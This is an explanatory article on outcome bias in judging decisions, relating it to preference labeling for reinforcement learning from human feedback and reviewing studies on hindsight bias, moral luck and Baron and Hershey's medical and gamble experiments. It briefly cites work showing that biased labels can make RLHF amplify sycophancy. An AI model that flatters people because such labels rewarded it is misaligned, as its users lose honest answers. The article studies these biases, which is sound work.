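# Outcome bias in human judgments of decision quality

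## Decisions, outcomes and comparisons of agent behaviour

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision higher when it turned out well than when it turned out badly, even though the result gives the rater no relevant new information about the decision. Psychologists have studied it in judgments of physicians, patients and gamblers. It also matters in machine learning, because a common way to train an artificial agent is to show people short recordings of its behaviour, ask which they prefer, and adjust the agent to do more of what they chose.

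Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, a practice task for learning agents, illustrates the difficulty. The agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it, earning a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The ice is slippery, and on one setting the agent moves in its intended direction with probability 3/4 and slides to each side with probability 1/8. Users can draw their own maps, so suppose one is a lane of three squares (start, plain ice, goal) with holes along both sides. In two recordings, the agent steps toward the goal from the middle square. It reaches the goal in one and slides sideways into a hole in the other.

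A labeler is a person who says which of two recordings is better. What should a labeler say about these two?

The question "which is better?" has two defensible answers because it doesn't specify whether the labeler should judge the agent's choice or where it ended up. The agent did the same thing both times, and no other move from that square would have given it a better chance, so a labeler judging the choice should rate the recordings equally. But a labeler judging the outcome would be right to pick the recording that ends at the goal, since that is a better place to end up than a hole. An engineer training the agent will draw the wrong lesson if they mistake a judgment of the outcome for a judgment of the choice.

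### Good choices that lose

Decision quality is how good a choice was given the options, probabilities and values available when someone made it. The outcome is what happened afterwards, including any effects of chance. The usual measure of decision quality is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the worth of each possible result by its probability and adding the products.

Say that a person may take $40 for certain or draw a ball from an urn of ten. Eight of the balls pay $100 and two cost $50. The draw is worth

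0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $50 = $80 − $10 = $70

on average, which beats the sure money by $30. One time in five, all the same, the person who draws ends up $50 poorer, and $90 worse off than if they had taken the $40. Drawing was still the better choice. Nothing about the options or the odds changed between the hand going into the urn and the hand coming out.

A poor decision can also turn out well. A $2 lottery ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $1,000 has an expected value of minus $1, so buying it was a poor decision even for someone who wins.

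Better choices lead to better outcomes in the long run. Drawing from the urn a hundred times, with the ball put back each time, brings in $7,000 on average, give or take about $600, while taking the sure money a hundred times brings in $4,000. A single draw may not show which choice is better.

The dollar amounts here stand in for how desirable each result is to the person choosing, which decision theorists call utility. For someone who would miss a rent payment after losing $50, the certain $40 may well be wiser, and the calculation should then use utilities instead of dollars. Those utilities are still values the person had before the draw.

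None of this is news to people who study decisions for a living. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who wrote in 1984 that "A decision is therefore a bet", and that its evaluation must depend on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Edwards himself called this "a very familiar elementary point". The complaint that people ignore it is much older. Baron and Hershey also quote Antoine Arnauld, who observed in 1662 that people censure someone who acted as wisely as the foreseeable circumstances allowed when chance then brings ill effects. Their own version is blunt: the outcome, by itself, could improve a decision only if the decision maker were clairvoyant. (An observer who does not know the odds is in a different position, and may learn something about them from the result.)

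### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent makes a long series of decisions under uncertainty, and each decision affects the later ones. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, gives the usual description. At each step the agent is in some state, which includes everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, and it picks an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, then produces a new state and a reward, which is a single number. These may depend partly on chance, in which case the state and action determine only their probabilities. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent aims to maximise the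 expected total reward over time.

The chapter's example is a battery-powered robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its charge is either high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1, and running the battery flat, after which somebody has to rescue the robot, gives a reward of minus 3. A search on a low battery may bring in cans or run the battery flat, with fixed probabilities. Two such robots with equally low charge could therefore both choose to search, and one could collect cans while the other ran flat and had to be rescued.

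Recharging brings no reward on the step when the robot does it. It can be the right move anyway, because of what a full battery makes possible later, and so an assessment of the robot's choices has to look past the next reward. Two quantities do this. The state value, V\*(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onward if it acts optimally. The action value, Q\*(s, a), is the total it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally after that. In the notation of Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, and leaving out any discount for delay,

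Q\*(s, a) = E[ r + V\*(s′) ]

V\*(s) = the largest Q\*(s, a) among the available actions,

where r is the reward on the next step, s′ is the state that follows, and E takes the average over everything chance might do.

In the icy lane, a step from the middle square toward the goal succeeds with probability 3/4 and otherwise ends in a hole, so its action value is 0.75. An agent on the start square needs two successful steps in a row, so that square's state value is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. The values of the other moves from the middle square follow from these.

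| Move from the middle square | Ends at the goal | Ends back at the start | Ends in a hole | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the goal | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| Back toward the start | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.42 |
| Toward either hole | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 0.20 |

An action value is the expected value of an agent's move, just as $70 was the expected value of the draw from the urn. Both recordings in the opening example show a move with an action value of 0.75, the highest available, so the two decisions are equally good.

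In the last row of the table, an agent steers straight at a hole but slides onto the goal instead, which happens one time in eight. A recording of this ends better than a recording of the sensible step that slipped, although steering at the hole was worth barely a quarter as much. Knox and colleagues give the similar example of buying a lottery ticket, a poor action with a lucky outcome.

Whoever wrote the map knows the slip probabilities and can calculate the action values from them. An agent that doesn't know the probabilities can still estimate the value of an action in a given state by averaging the total reward that followed each time it took that action there. With enough repetitions, the average converges on the true value. A labeler who watches one recording sees only one of those repetitions.

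### From labels to a reward function

*Frozen Lake* comes with a reward function, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A person can recognise when either goes well, but would struggle to express it as a formula over a robot's sensor readings. They had people compare examples of behaviour and worked out a reward function from the comparisons. Researchers call the general approach reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

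The unit of comparison is a segment, a short stretch of the agent's behaviour recorded as a sequence of states and actions. In Christiano and colleagues' version the labeler watches two segments as video clips, each one to two seconds long, and says that one is better, that they are equally good, or that they cannot be compared. The system discards pairs that the labeler could not compare. Three processes then run side by side:

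1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the reward that the current reward function predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of segments from this behaviour and sends them to labelers.
3. A fitting procedure adjusts the reward function so that it agrees better with all the labels collected so far.

The labelers were contractors who received a one- or two-sentence description of the task and spent an average of three to five seconds on each pair of segments. Unlike in the ice example, the two segments generally began from different states, so a labeler had to account for the difficulty of each starting position as well as the agent's actions and chance.

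The fitting step needs a preference model, a formula for the probability that a labeler prefers one segment to another. Nearly everyone uses the logistic choice rule. Give each segment a score u. The probability that a labeler picks segment A over segment B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 for segment A raises it to 0.73, a lead of 2 to 0.88 and a lead of 4 to 0.98. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Statisticians call the rule the Bradley–Terry model, and economists and psychologists call it the Luce–Shepard choice rule.

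Researchers disagree about what should go into the score. Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted rewards within the segment. Knox and colleagues call this sum the partial return and argue instead for regret, which measures how far the agent's actions fell short of the best available.

Whichever score they choose, engineers fit the reward function by penalising it for each label. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's answer, so it is larger for answers the model considered improbable. If the model gave A a probability of 0.88, the penalty is 0.13 if the labeler chose A and 2.13 if the labeler chose B. An answer of "equally good" counts as half a vote for each segment, which makes the penalty smallest when the scores are equal. Across many labels, fitting makes the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, as far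 as the reward function's flexibility allows.

When labelers call the two recordings on the ice equal, the two scores move closer together. If three labelers in four prefer the recording that ends at the goal, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, whatever their reasons for preferring it.

The procedure dates from 2017 and is still standard. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* that most methods for learning rewards from preferences still follow it closely, and mainly add ways to use fewer labels or train the policy better. The procedure also applies to language models with little change. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, state the same rule for two written answers to a prompt instead of two segments.

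Labelers also make mistakes. The logistic rule assumes that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap between two segments grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the better clip is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 0.95. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that human labelers got 5 to 10% of comparisons wrong, which made little difference in most of the games but did significant harm in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

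Collecting more labels tends to average out errors that are equally likely in either direction, but not a bias that many labelers share. In an illustration from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) shift the probability of preferring one option by 0.15 in a fifth of the labels, which moves the overall probability from 0.50 to 0.53 no matter how many labels are collected. A reward function fitted to these labels then has the same bias. Shapira and colleagues prove, for an idealised version of the procedure, that training an agent on such a reward can make the favoured behaviour more common.

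## What counts as outcome bias, and what does not

Sally and John drink the same amount at a bar, and both drive home. Sally hits and kills a child who stumbles in front of her car, while John arrives without incident. Kneer and Machery (2019) use this example in *No luck for moral luck* to introduce a puzzle about blame. The example is also a good test of what counts as outcome bias, because people can treat the two drivers differently without misjudging their decisions. For instance, a court might send Sally to prison and only fine John, while holding that driving home was an equally bad decision for both.

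### Who knew what

Baron and Hershey divide information about the possible outcomes and their probabilities into three classes, according to who has it. They call the decision maker the actor and the person rating the decision the judge.

- *Actor Information* is what only the actor knows, at the time of the decision. Sally might know that her brakes are worn.
- *Joint Information* is what the actor knew when deciding and the judge also knows when rating. The amount Sally drank belongs here if the judge has seen her bar bill.
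- *Judge Information* is what only the judge knows, at the time of the rating. The child's death belongs here, since Sally could not have known about it when she started the car.

An outcome can be a clue to Actor Information. Suppose a rater knows only that a driver left the bar, and thinks the driver is as likely to be drunk as sober. Suppose also that drunk drivers hit someone on one trip in 1,000 and sober drivers on one trip in 10,000. If the rater then learns that this driver hit someone, the probability that the driver was drunk rises from 50% to

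0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0001) ≈ 91%.

It is now reasonable to infer from the accident that the driver's decision was worse. But a rater who has seen Sally's and John's bar bills already knows that both were drunk, so the accident is no further evidence of that. If the rater also knows everything else the drivers knew, the accident adds no information about the quality of their decisions, and rating Sally's lower because of it is outcome bias.

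Researchers therefore can't demonstrate outcome bias just by showing that people take outcomes into account. Baron and Hershey make this complaint about several earlier studies. In one (Mitchell and Kalb, 1981), nurses read about poor work by other nurses, such as leaving a bed rail down. In some versions the patient then fell out of bed, and in others no harm followed. The outcome changed how responsible the readers held the nurse and how probable they thought the outcome had been. These changes may have been reasonable, because a fall is some evidence that the patient was confused or sleeping badly, which the nurse on the ward could have noticed and the readers could not.

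Researchers can test for outcome bias by telling raters everything relevant that the decision maker knew and varying only the outcome. This test misses some errors. Baron and Hershey suspect that people also give outcomes too much weight when the decision maker had private information, but to show this, a researcher would have to work out how much weight the outcome deserved.

Raters may also disbelieve what the experimenter tells them. A participant who reads that Sally and John drank the same amount might still suspect, after learning of the accident, that Sally drank more. Baron and Hershey still count the resulting judgment as biased if the participant has no good reason for the disbelief.

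### Two paths from outcome to rating

Even when there is no private information to uncover, an outcome can affect the rating in two ways. Baron and Hershey draw them as separate paths:

Outcome → judged probability of that outcome → rating of the decision

Outcome → rating of the decision

Suppose Sally and John each had a one in 1,000 chance of hitting someone on the drive home. On the first path, a rater hears that Sally hit a child and concludes that her chance must have been more like one in 50. Her decision now looks far more reckless than John's, so the rater marks it down. On the second path, the rater accepts one in 1,000 for both drivers but still marks Sally's decision down.

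The first path is hard to assess because it can be reasonable to revise a probability after the event. If nobody had realised that children cut across Sally's road at night, the accident is a good reason to think the road more dangerous than anyone supposed. Kneer and Machery distinguish between *ex ante* probability, which people assess at the time of the action, and *ex post* probability, which takes the outcome into account. They note that criminal law and most ethical theories define negligence by *ex ante* probability. A rater who has learned something about the road may be right to raise the *ex post* probability, but would still be wrong to blame Sally for ignoring a risk she had no way to learn about before she set off.

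Experimenters can block the first path by stating the probabilities. Baron and Hershey did this to test whether any effect remained through the second.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overstate, after learning an outcome, how probable or foreseeable it was beforehand. The rater who raised the estimated risk from one in 1,000 to one in 50 showed this bias if the accident revealed nothing new about the risk. Hindsight bias is an error about the odds, and someone can make it without judging the decision.

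The classic demonstration is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with a list of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence presenting a different outcome as the real one, so three of these groups read something false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

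In one sample, students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, and students who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. In every one, people who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than people who read no ending, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

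The endings also changed which facts the students thought important. According to one line of the passage, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read of a British victory rated the line's relevance at 5.8 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.1.

Fischhoff conceded that it is hard to say whether the students were wrong to revise their estimates, because nobody knows the true odds of a single war and an outcome might teach a reader something about them. In a second experiment he therefore asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know what had happened. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher, on average, than students who had not known it. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of others who had not been told the outcome, and those who knew an outcome guessed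 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. Baron and Hershey point out that in this kind of test the outcome cannot reveal any Actor Information, because the people whose answers the students were guessing had read the same passage.

Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found a medium-sized bias of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) did not find one, in studies that also looked at symptoms of depression. The bias is probably real, because Chen and colleagues' sample was large and other experiments point the same way. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) found that harmful outcomes raised perceived probabilities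 in a series of preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. Still, the bias may not appear in every study.

Hindsight bias can cause outcome bias by changing how likely the rater thinks the outcome was. It can't be the cause when the rater accepts the stated odds and marks the decision down anyway.

### Blame that grows with the harm

Suppose Sally's car had hit a fence instead of a child. She would have made the same decision with the same information, but most people would want a lighter punishment. Similarly, Walster reported in 1966 that people judged a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was more severe.

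Walster's explanation was that people want to believe they can control events. If bad decisions or bad people cause bad outcomes, then correcting the decisions or punishing the people will prevent those outcomes. Baron and Hershey say that participants who reasoned this way would be making an error, though a different one from outcome bias. They also doubt that the participants were rating the decision at all. "Responsible" can mean deserving of punishment, and there are good reasons to punish more when the harm is greater. It is often hard to establish what a driver knew, and the amount of damage is some evidence of how careless the driver was. Even when the facts are clear, a fixed rule of punishing greater harm more severely may set a clearer precedent.

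Later researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by also asking about negligence, meaning whether the person should have been aware of a substantial risk. Nobes and colleagues (2023) observe that most studies of moral judgment leave negligence out, varying only the person's intention and the outcome. In *They should have known better*, an article on accidental harm, participants read about a driver and rated her negligence as well as the blame and punishment she deserved. The outcome had only a slight effect on blame and wrongness, and most of that effect came through their ratings of her negligence. For punishment, however, most participants assigned a lot when the driver had been negligent and the outcome was bad, but not when only one of these was true.

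Kneer and Skoczeń found something similar using a story about a strawberry farmer, Ms. Russel, whose workers sleep near a river that flooded two years earlier. This year she spends the money for flood protection on refurbishing their kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children. They assigned 169 participants to one of the two versions and asked how likely a flood had been, whether Ms. Russel should have been aware of the risk, and how much blame and punishment she deserved.

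All of these ratings were harsher after the flood. Participants even thought that she had less reason to expect a dry year, although they had read that nobody saw the storm coming. Kneer and Skoczeń then used a mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect passes through other variables. Once they accounted for perceived probability and negligence, the outcome no longer significantly affected blame. Those two variables explained only about a third of its effect on punishment.

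Because the participants gave all their ratings after learning the outcome, the correlations in the mediation analysis fit another explanation equally well, in which people first blame the farmer and then decide that the flood was foreseeable. But if Kneer and Skoczeń are right about the order, much of the blame that follows a bad outcome arises because learning the outcome makes people judge it more probable. Experimenters who state the odds, as Baron and Hershey did, remove most of this effect and measure what remains.

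Punishment is a poor measure of outcome bias. Participants who want Sally punished more than John may have misjudged her decision, or they may believe that people who kill someone should be punished more.

### Moral luck

In the 1970s, the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel used the same pair of drivers to pose a problem for ethics. Many people accept that people are morally responsible only for what is under their control, which Kneer and Machery call the Control Principle. Sally had no more control than John over whether a child would be in the road. Yet philosophers have supposed that people find her more blameworthy, a judgment Kneer and Machery call the Difference Intuition. Philosophers call this apparent dependence of moral judgment on things outside a person's control moral luck.

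Martin and Cushman (2016) list four kinds of luck. Constitutive luck concerns the character a person happens to have, circumstantial luck the situations they happen to face, and causal luck the earlier events that made them act as they did. Resultant luck concerns how their actions turn out. Sally and John differ in this last kind, which psychologists study most.

Resultant moral luck resembles outcome bias, but it concerns blame, while outcome bias is a mistake about how good a choice was. Philosophers disagree about whether Sally is more blameworthy than John, and someone who thinks she is can consistently rate the two decisions exactly alike. They might say that both drivers took the same unjustifiable risk, and that Sally now also has a death to answer for. If a researcher finds that participants blame Sally more, that alone does not show that the participants made an error.

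The wording of the question therefore matters a great deal. Kneer and Machery summarise experiments, published by Fiery Cushman in 2008, in which outcomes strongly affected judgments of blame and punishment but only marginally affected judgments of wrongness and permissibility. Cushman argues that people judge wrongness mainly by what someone believed and intended, but also consider the harm caused when they judge blame and punishment. On this account, people would call Sally's and John's driving about equally wrong but blame Sally more.

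Kneer and Machery tested the idea with a story about two mothers, Anna and Beth. Each leaves her two-year-old son beside a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. Anna comes back to find her son drowned, and Beth's son is standing where she left him. In the first study, 196 participants read about one mother only. In the second, 95 read about both and rated each.

| Judgment | Gap between mothers, separate groups | Gap between mothers, same participants | Participants who rated both mothers the same |
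|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

The gaps are in standard deviations, and a positive number means a harsher judgment of Anna. Every gap shrank when the same people rated both mothers, and the great majority then gave identical ratings for everything except punishment. In a further study, Kneer and Machery asked 89 people directly whether the mothers were alike. More than 80% agreed that the mothers were equally wrong and blameworthy and that their actions were equally impermissible, but only 52% agreed that they deserved the same punishment.

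In these studies, judgments of blame resembled judgments of wrongness, whereas Cushman had found that they resembled judgments of punishment. Kneer and Machery also conclude more broadly that the puzzle of moral luck "simply" does not arise, because most people who consider both cases do not share the intuition that creates it.

That conclusion is open to doubt. People who rate two nearly identical stories in a row may try to be consistent, even if they would have judged each story differently on its own. And philosophers who hold that Sally is more blameworthy need not change their view because most participants disagree, just as Kneer and Machery would not need to change theirs if most had agreed. The narrower finding is secure enough: people who can see both outcomes mostly think that the outcome should make no difference to wrongness or blame. This makes it more plausible that the gap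 between the separate groups' ratings is an error by the participants' own standards.

Kneer and Machery looked for the source of that gap in a study of 566 people, each of whom again read about one mother. Participants attributed similar knowledge and beliefs about the danger to Anna and Beth. But they put the probability of an accident at 59% on average when the child had drowned and 47% when he hadn't, and they agreed more strongly that Anna should have realised the danger. As with Ms. Russel, the outcome seems to have affected moral judgment partly by changing how likely the harm seemed. Kneer and Machery leave open whether the outcome also affected moral judgment directly.

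Kneer and Machery point out that most judgments outside the laboratory resemble those made by the separate groups. For example, a court hears about a driver who killed a child, but not about another who drove the same way and got home safely.

### The Gino papers on ethical judgment

Francesca Gino, Don Moore and Max Bazerman used the phrase "outcome bias in ethical judgments" in the title of a 2009 paper that is among the best-known work on outcomes and ethics. Kneer and Machery report that, in this paper's findings, outcomes affected ratings of how unethical an action was as much as they affected blame and punishment. They also report that people prompted to think slowly and analytically gave the outcome less weight than people prompted to rely on intuition.

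There are reasons for caution about both claims. The second study in a related 2010 paper by Gino, Lisa Shu and Bazerman reported that chance outcomes changed observers' judgments of how ethical a decision was, especially when the observers could identify the victim. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* repeated the study with a preregistered analysis, and the main result did not replicate. One failed replication does not show that the original study was flawed, and this one did not test the 2009 paper.

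The general claim that outcomes influence moral judgment doesn't depend on either paper, because Kneer and Machery and Kneer and Skoczeń found the effect in their own data. The claim that outcomes affect judgments of right and wrong as much as judgments about punishment has weaker support. In Kneer and Machery's comparison of separate groups, the gap for punishment was nearly twice the gap for wrongness, although with 196 participants the margins of error overlapped. Their study of 566 people also found a larger gap for punishment, and that difference was statistically significant.

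## The experiments that isolated the effect

In their 1988 experiments, Baron and Hershey stated the odds and asked about the quality of the thinking behind each decision, to separate outcome bias from hindsight bias and from views about punishment. They varied only the outcome. In all five experiments, undergraduates thought better of a decision, or of the person who made it, when it had turned out well.

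### A bypass operation with an 8% death rate

In the best-known case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other it fails and the man dies.

Baron and Hershey chose 8% because pilot data suggested that students would find the decision difficult at that figure. In Experiment 1 they paid 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate this and other medical decisions from −3 to 3. A rating of 3 meant the decision was clearly correct and the opposite inexcusable, 0 meant the decision and its opposite were equally good, and −3 meant the decision was incorrect and inexcusable. The instructions reminded students to evaluate "the decision itself,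 the quality of thinking that went into it".

The questionnaire contained seven pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome. Each student rated both cases in every pair, with the two placed as far apart as possible.

| Decision | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses heart surgery | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Patient chooses heart surgery | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
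| Physician chooses liver surgery | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.75 |
| Patient chooses liver surgery | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Physician orders a test too inaccurate to affect treatment | 1.15 | 1.20 | −0.05 |
| Physician picks one of two tests, which indicates disease A | −0.07 | −1.30 | 1.23 |
| Physician picks one of two tests, which indicates disease B | −0.22 | −1.35 | 1.13 |

On average, success raised the rating by 0.70 points, a difference that chance would produce less than one time in a thousand. Students rated the successful case higher in 44.3% of the 140 matched pairs, the failed case higher in 9.3%, and both cases equally in the other 46.4%. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the effect would probably have been larger if each student had seen only one outcome.

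The last two rows of the table are useful because the correct rating is known. The physician has to find out which of two equally likely diseases a patient has. Treatment for disease A always works, and treatment for disease B works one time in three. Test 1 correctly identifies 92% of patients with A and 80% of patients with B, while Test 2 identifies 86% and 98%. The chances of a successful treatment are therefore

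Test 1: ½ × 0.92 × 1 + ½ × 0.80 × ⅓ ≈ 0.593

Test 2: ½ × 0.86 × 1 + ½ × 0.98 × ⅓ ≈ 0.593

The tests are equally good, so the choice of Test 1 deserves a rating of 0. The students came close to this when the treatment succeeded, but rated the same choice more than a point lower when it failed. Few of them can have done the calculation in their heads, but they had the same figures both times, so they should have given the same rating however they interpreted them.

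In the one pair that showed no effect, a physician ordered a test for a foot infection and then treated the patient even though the result was negative. Perhaps the outcome made no difference because the test had little to do with whether the patient recovered.

Students might have suspected that a physician knew more than the story mentioned, but they had less reason to suspect this when the patient made the decision. The average effect was indeed smaller for patients' decisions (0.48) than for physicians' (0.80), though still present.

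### Which arguments come to mind

Baron and Hershey suspected that outcomes affect ratings by making some arguments more salient than others. When a patient dies during surgery, for example, the risk of death becomes hard to ignore, even for a rater trying to imagine not knowing the outcome. They tested this idea in Experiment 2 with 41 students and a wider scale, from −30 to 30.

After rating each decision, the students also rated the importance of several arguments about it, from 0 for irrelevant to 30 for decisive. One argument against surgery was that it might kill the patient, which would be worse than ten more years with pain, and one argument for it was that it might succeed, which would be better. For each decision, Baron and Hershey subtracted the total importance of the arguments against what the decision maker had done from the total importance of the arguments for it. If salience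 explains outcome bias, this difference should be higher after good outcomes.

It was higher when a physician had chosen surgery, but not when a patient had. Yet success raised the ratings of both, by an average of 4.97 points for physicians' choices and 4.15 for patients'. Baron and Hershey could not explain the discrepancy, and concluded that salience accounts for only part of the bias.

They found the same pattern, an outcome effect without a shift in the arguments, in a set of cases about an X-ray. A woman has a 5% chance of a cancer that becomes more painful to treat the longer treatment is delayed. She and her physician agree to treat it immediately only if the probability reaches 20%. The X-ray detects 80% of cancers, but also gives a false alarm for 20% of people without cancer. A positive result would therefore raise the probability of cancer to

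(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%.

The physician should skip the X-ray, since even a positive result could not justify treatment and the X-ray has its own costs and dangers. Students rated skipping it −1.0 on average when the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer. They rated doing the X-ray 16.8 and 11.2, respectively.

The outcome changed these ratings by 6 to 8 points. Regardless of the outcome, the students also rated the pointless X-ray about 18 to 20 points above the correct decision to skip it, a larger mistake that removing outcome bias would not have corrected.

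### Gambles and foregone outcomes

Real medical decisions are rarely as simple as these stories, so a student might reasonably doubt that a physician knew only a death rate. Baron and Hershey therefore used gambles in Experiment 3. They told 40 students to assume that a fair roulette wheel determined every chance outcome and that the decision maker had no relevant information that the students lacked.

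In one story, a man invited to view some property can take a certain $200 prize or an 80% chance of $300. The gamble is worth $240 on average. He has to choose in advance, and he will find out whether the gamble would have paid off even if he takes the $200.

This last detail let Baron and Hershey test the effect of a foregone outcome, meaning what the rejected option would have produced. People rarely know this outcome in medicine, but investors often do, because they can look up the price of a share they decided not to buy.

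The table shows the average ratings on the scale from −30 to 30. In the first four rows the decision maker took the riskier option, and in the last four he turned it down.

| Option chosen | Option rejected | Rating if the riskier option won | Rating if the riskier option lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $300 | $200 for certain | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| 20% chance of $300 | 25% chance of $200 | 12.6 | 5.2 |
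| 50% chance of $200 | $100 for certain | 3.0 | −8.9 |
| 10% chance of $200 | $20 for certain | 2.1 | −4.2 |
| $200 for certain | 80% chance of $300 | 9.3 | 15.1 |
| 25% chance of $200, which he won | 20% chance of $300 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| $100 for certain | 50% chance of $200 | 12.4 | 18.1 |
| $20 for certain | 10% chance of $200 | 8.7 | 14.6 |

When the decision maker took the riskier option, students rated his decision 9.91 points higher on average if he won than if he lost. For the $300 gamble, losing turned a favourable rating into an unfavourable one. The ratings should have been the same, because the gamble was equally sensible in both versions before the wheel stopped. Neither rating is obviously wrong on its own, since a cautious person might sensibly prefer the certain $200.

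In the last four rows, the decision maker ended up with the same amount of money in both versions, and the only difference was what he would have won by choosing the other option. Students still rated his decision 5.03 points higher on average when the option he had rejected turned out badly. This effect was about half as large as the effect of winning or losing, although the same amounts of money depended on the wheel in both cases.

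Baron and Hershey connect this result with regret theory, which economists proposed in 1982 to explain how people choose under uncertainty. According to the theory, people anticipate comparing what they get with what they would have got if they had chosen differently. Someone might buy a share partly because they would regret missing out if its price rose. (Knox and colleagues use "regret" differently in reward learning, as a measure of an agent's suboptimal actions.) Baron and Hershey suggest that a rater makes a similar comparison afterwards, but gives too much weight to the outcome that occurred and too little to the ones that might have.

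### Predicting a physician's competence

People often say "bad decision" when they mean a decision that turned out badly. A student who understood the question this way would be right to give a lower rating after a death. In Experiment 4, Baron and Hershey therefore asked students afterwards whether they thought the outcome should count. They analysed only the ratings of students who said it should not.

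They asked for a second judgment that would be harder to misread. Students predicted the physician's future competence as a decision maker on a scale from 0 to 100, imagining that patients would use these predictions to choose a physician. The instructions said that hospital staff, not the physician who made the decision, would carry out the procedure, that the patient had asked for the physician's advice, and that the physician had no more relevant information than the student.

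On the scale from −30 to 30, the 29 students who said outcomes should not affect ratings of the decision still rated it an average of 2.90 points higher after a good outcome. The 25 who said outcomes should not affect predictions of competence rated competence 3.41 points higher. Students who showed more bias in one judgment tended to show more in the other, with a correlation of 0.85.

These effects are small, and the competence result depends heavily on one pair of cases. In that pair, the death rate from heart surgery was 4% in one hospital study and 12% in another. Students rated the physician's competence at 77.8 out of 100 after a success and 66.2 after a death. In the other five pairs, the average difference was less than 2 points.

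### The mystery deck

Experiment 5 tested whether outcomes affect whom people are willing to trust with a decision. Baron and Hershey gave questionnaires to 111 students in Baron's course on thinking and decision making. This time, no student saw two versions that differed only in the outcome.

The students imagined that a classmate would choose between two decks of cards for both of them. Each of them would win $20 if the card drawn was red and nothing if it was black. The ordinary deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, while the mystery deck had an unknown mixture. The classmate drew from one deck, put the card back, and then drew from the other. Both draws won or both lost, depending on the version.

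Before and after learning this, each participant said whether they would let the other student make two more choices for them. They answered at eight prices, ranging from being paid $5 to paying $5. Baron and Hershey then counted how many participants had become more willing and how many had become less willing.

When the mystery deck came first, the student who lost made the better second choice. If every mixture of red and black cards in the mystery deck was equally likely, drawing one red card raised the probability that the next card from that deck would be red from 1/2 to about 2/3, and drawing one black card lowered it to about 1/3. The probability for the ordinary deck was 1/2 either way. Switching to the ordinary deck therefore lowered a winner's chance of winning again from about 2/3 to 1/2, but raised a loser's chance of winning from about 1/3 to 1/2.

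| Version | More willing to let the student decide | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery deck first, both draws won | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery deck first, both draws lost | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary deck first, both draws won | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary deck first, both draws lost | 2 | 8 | 16 |

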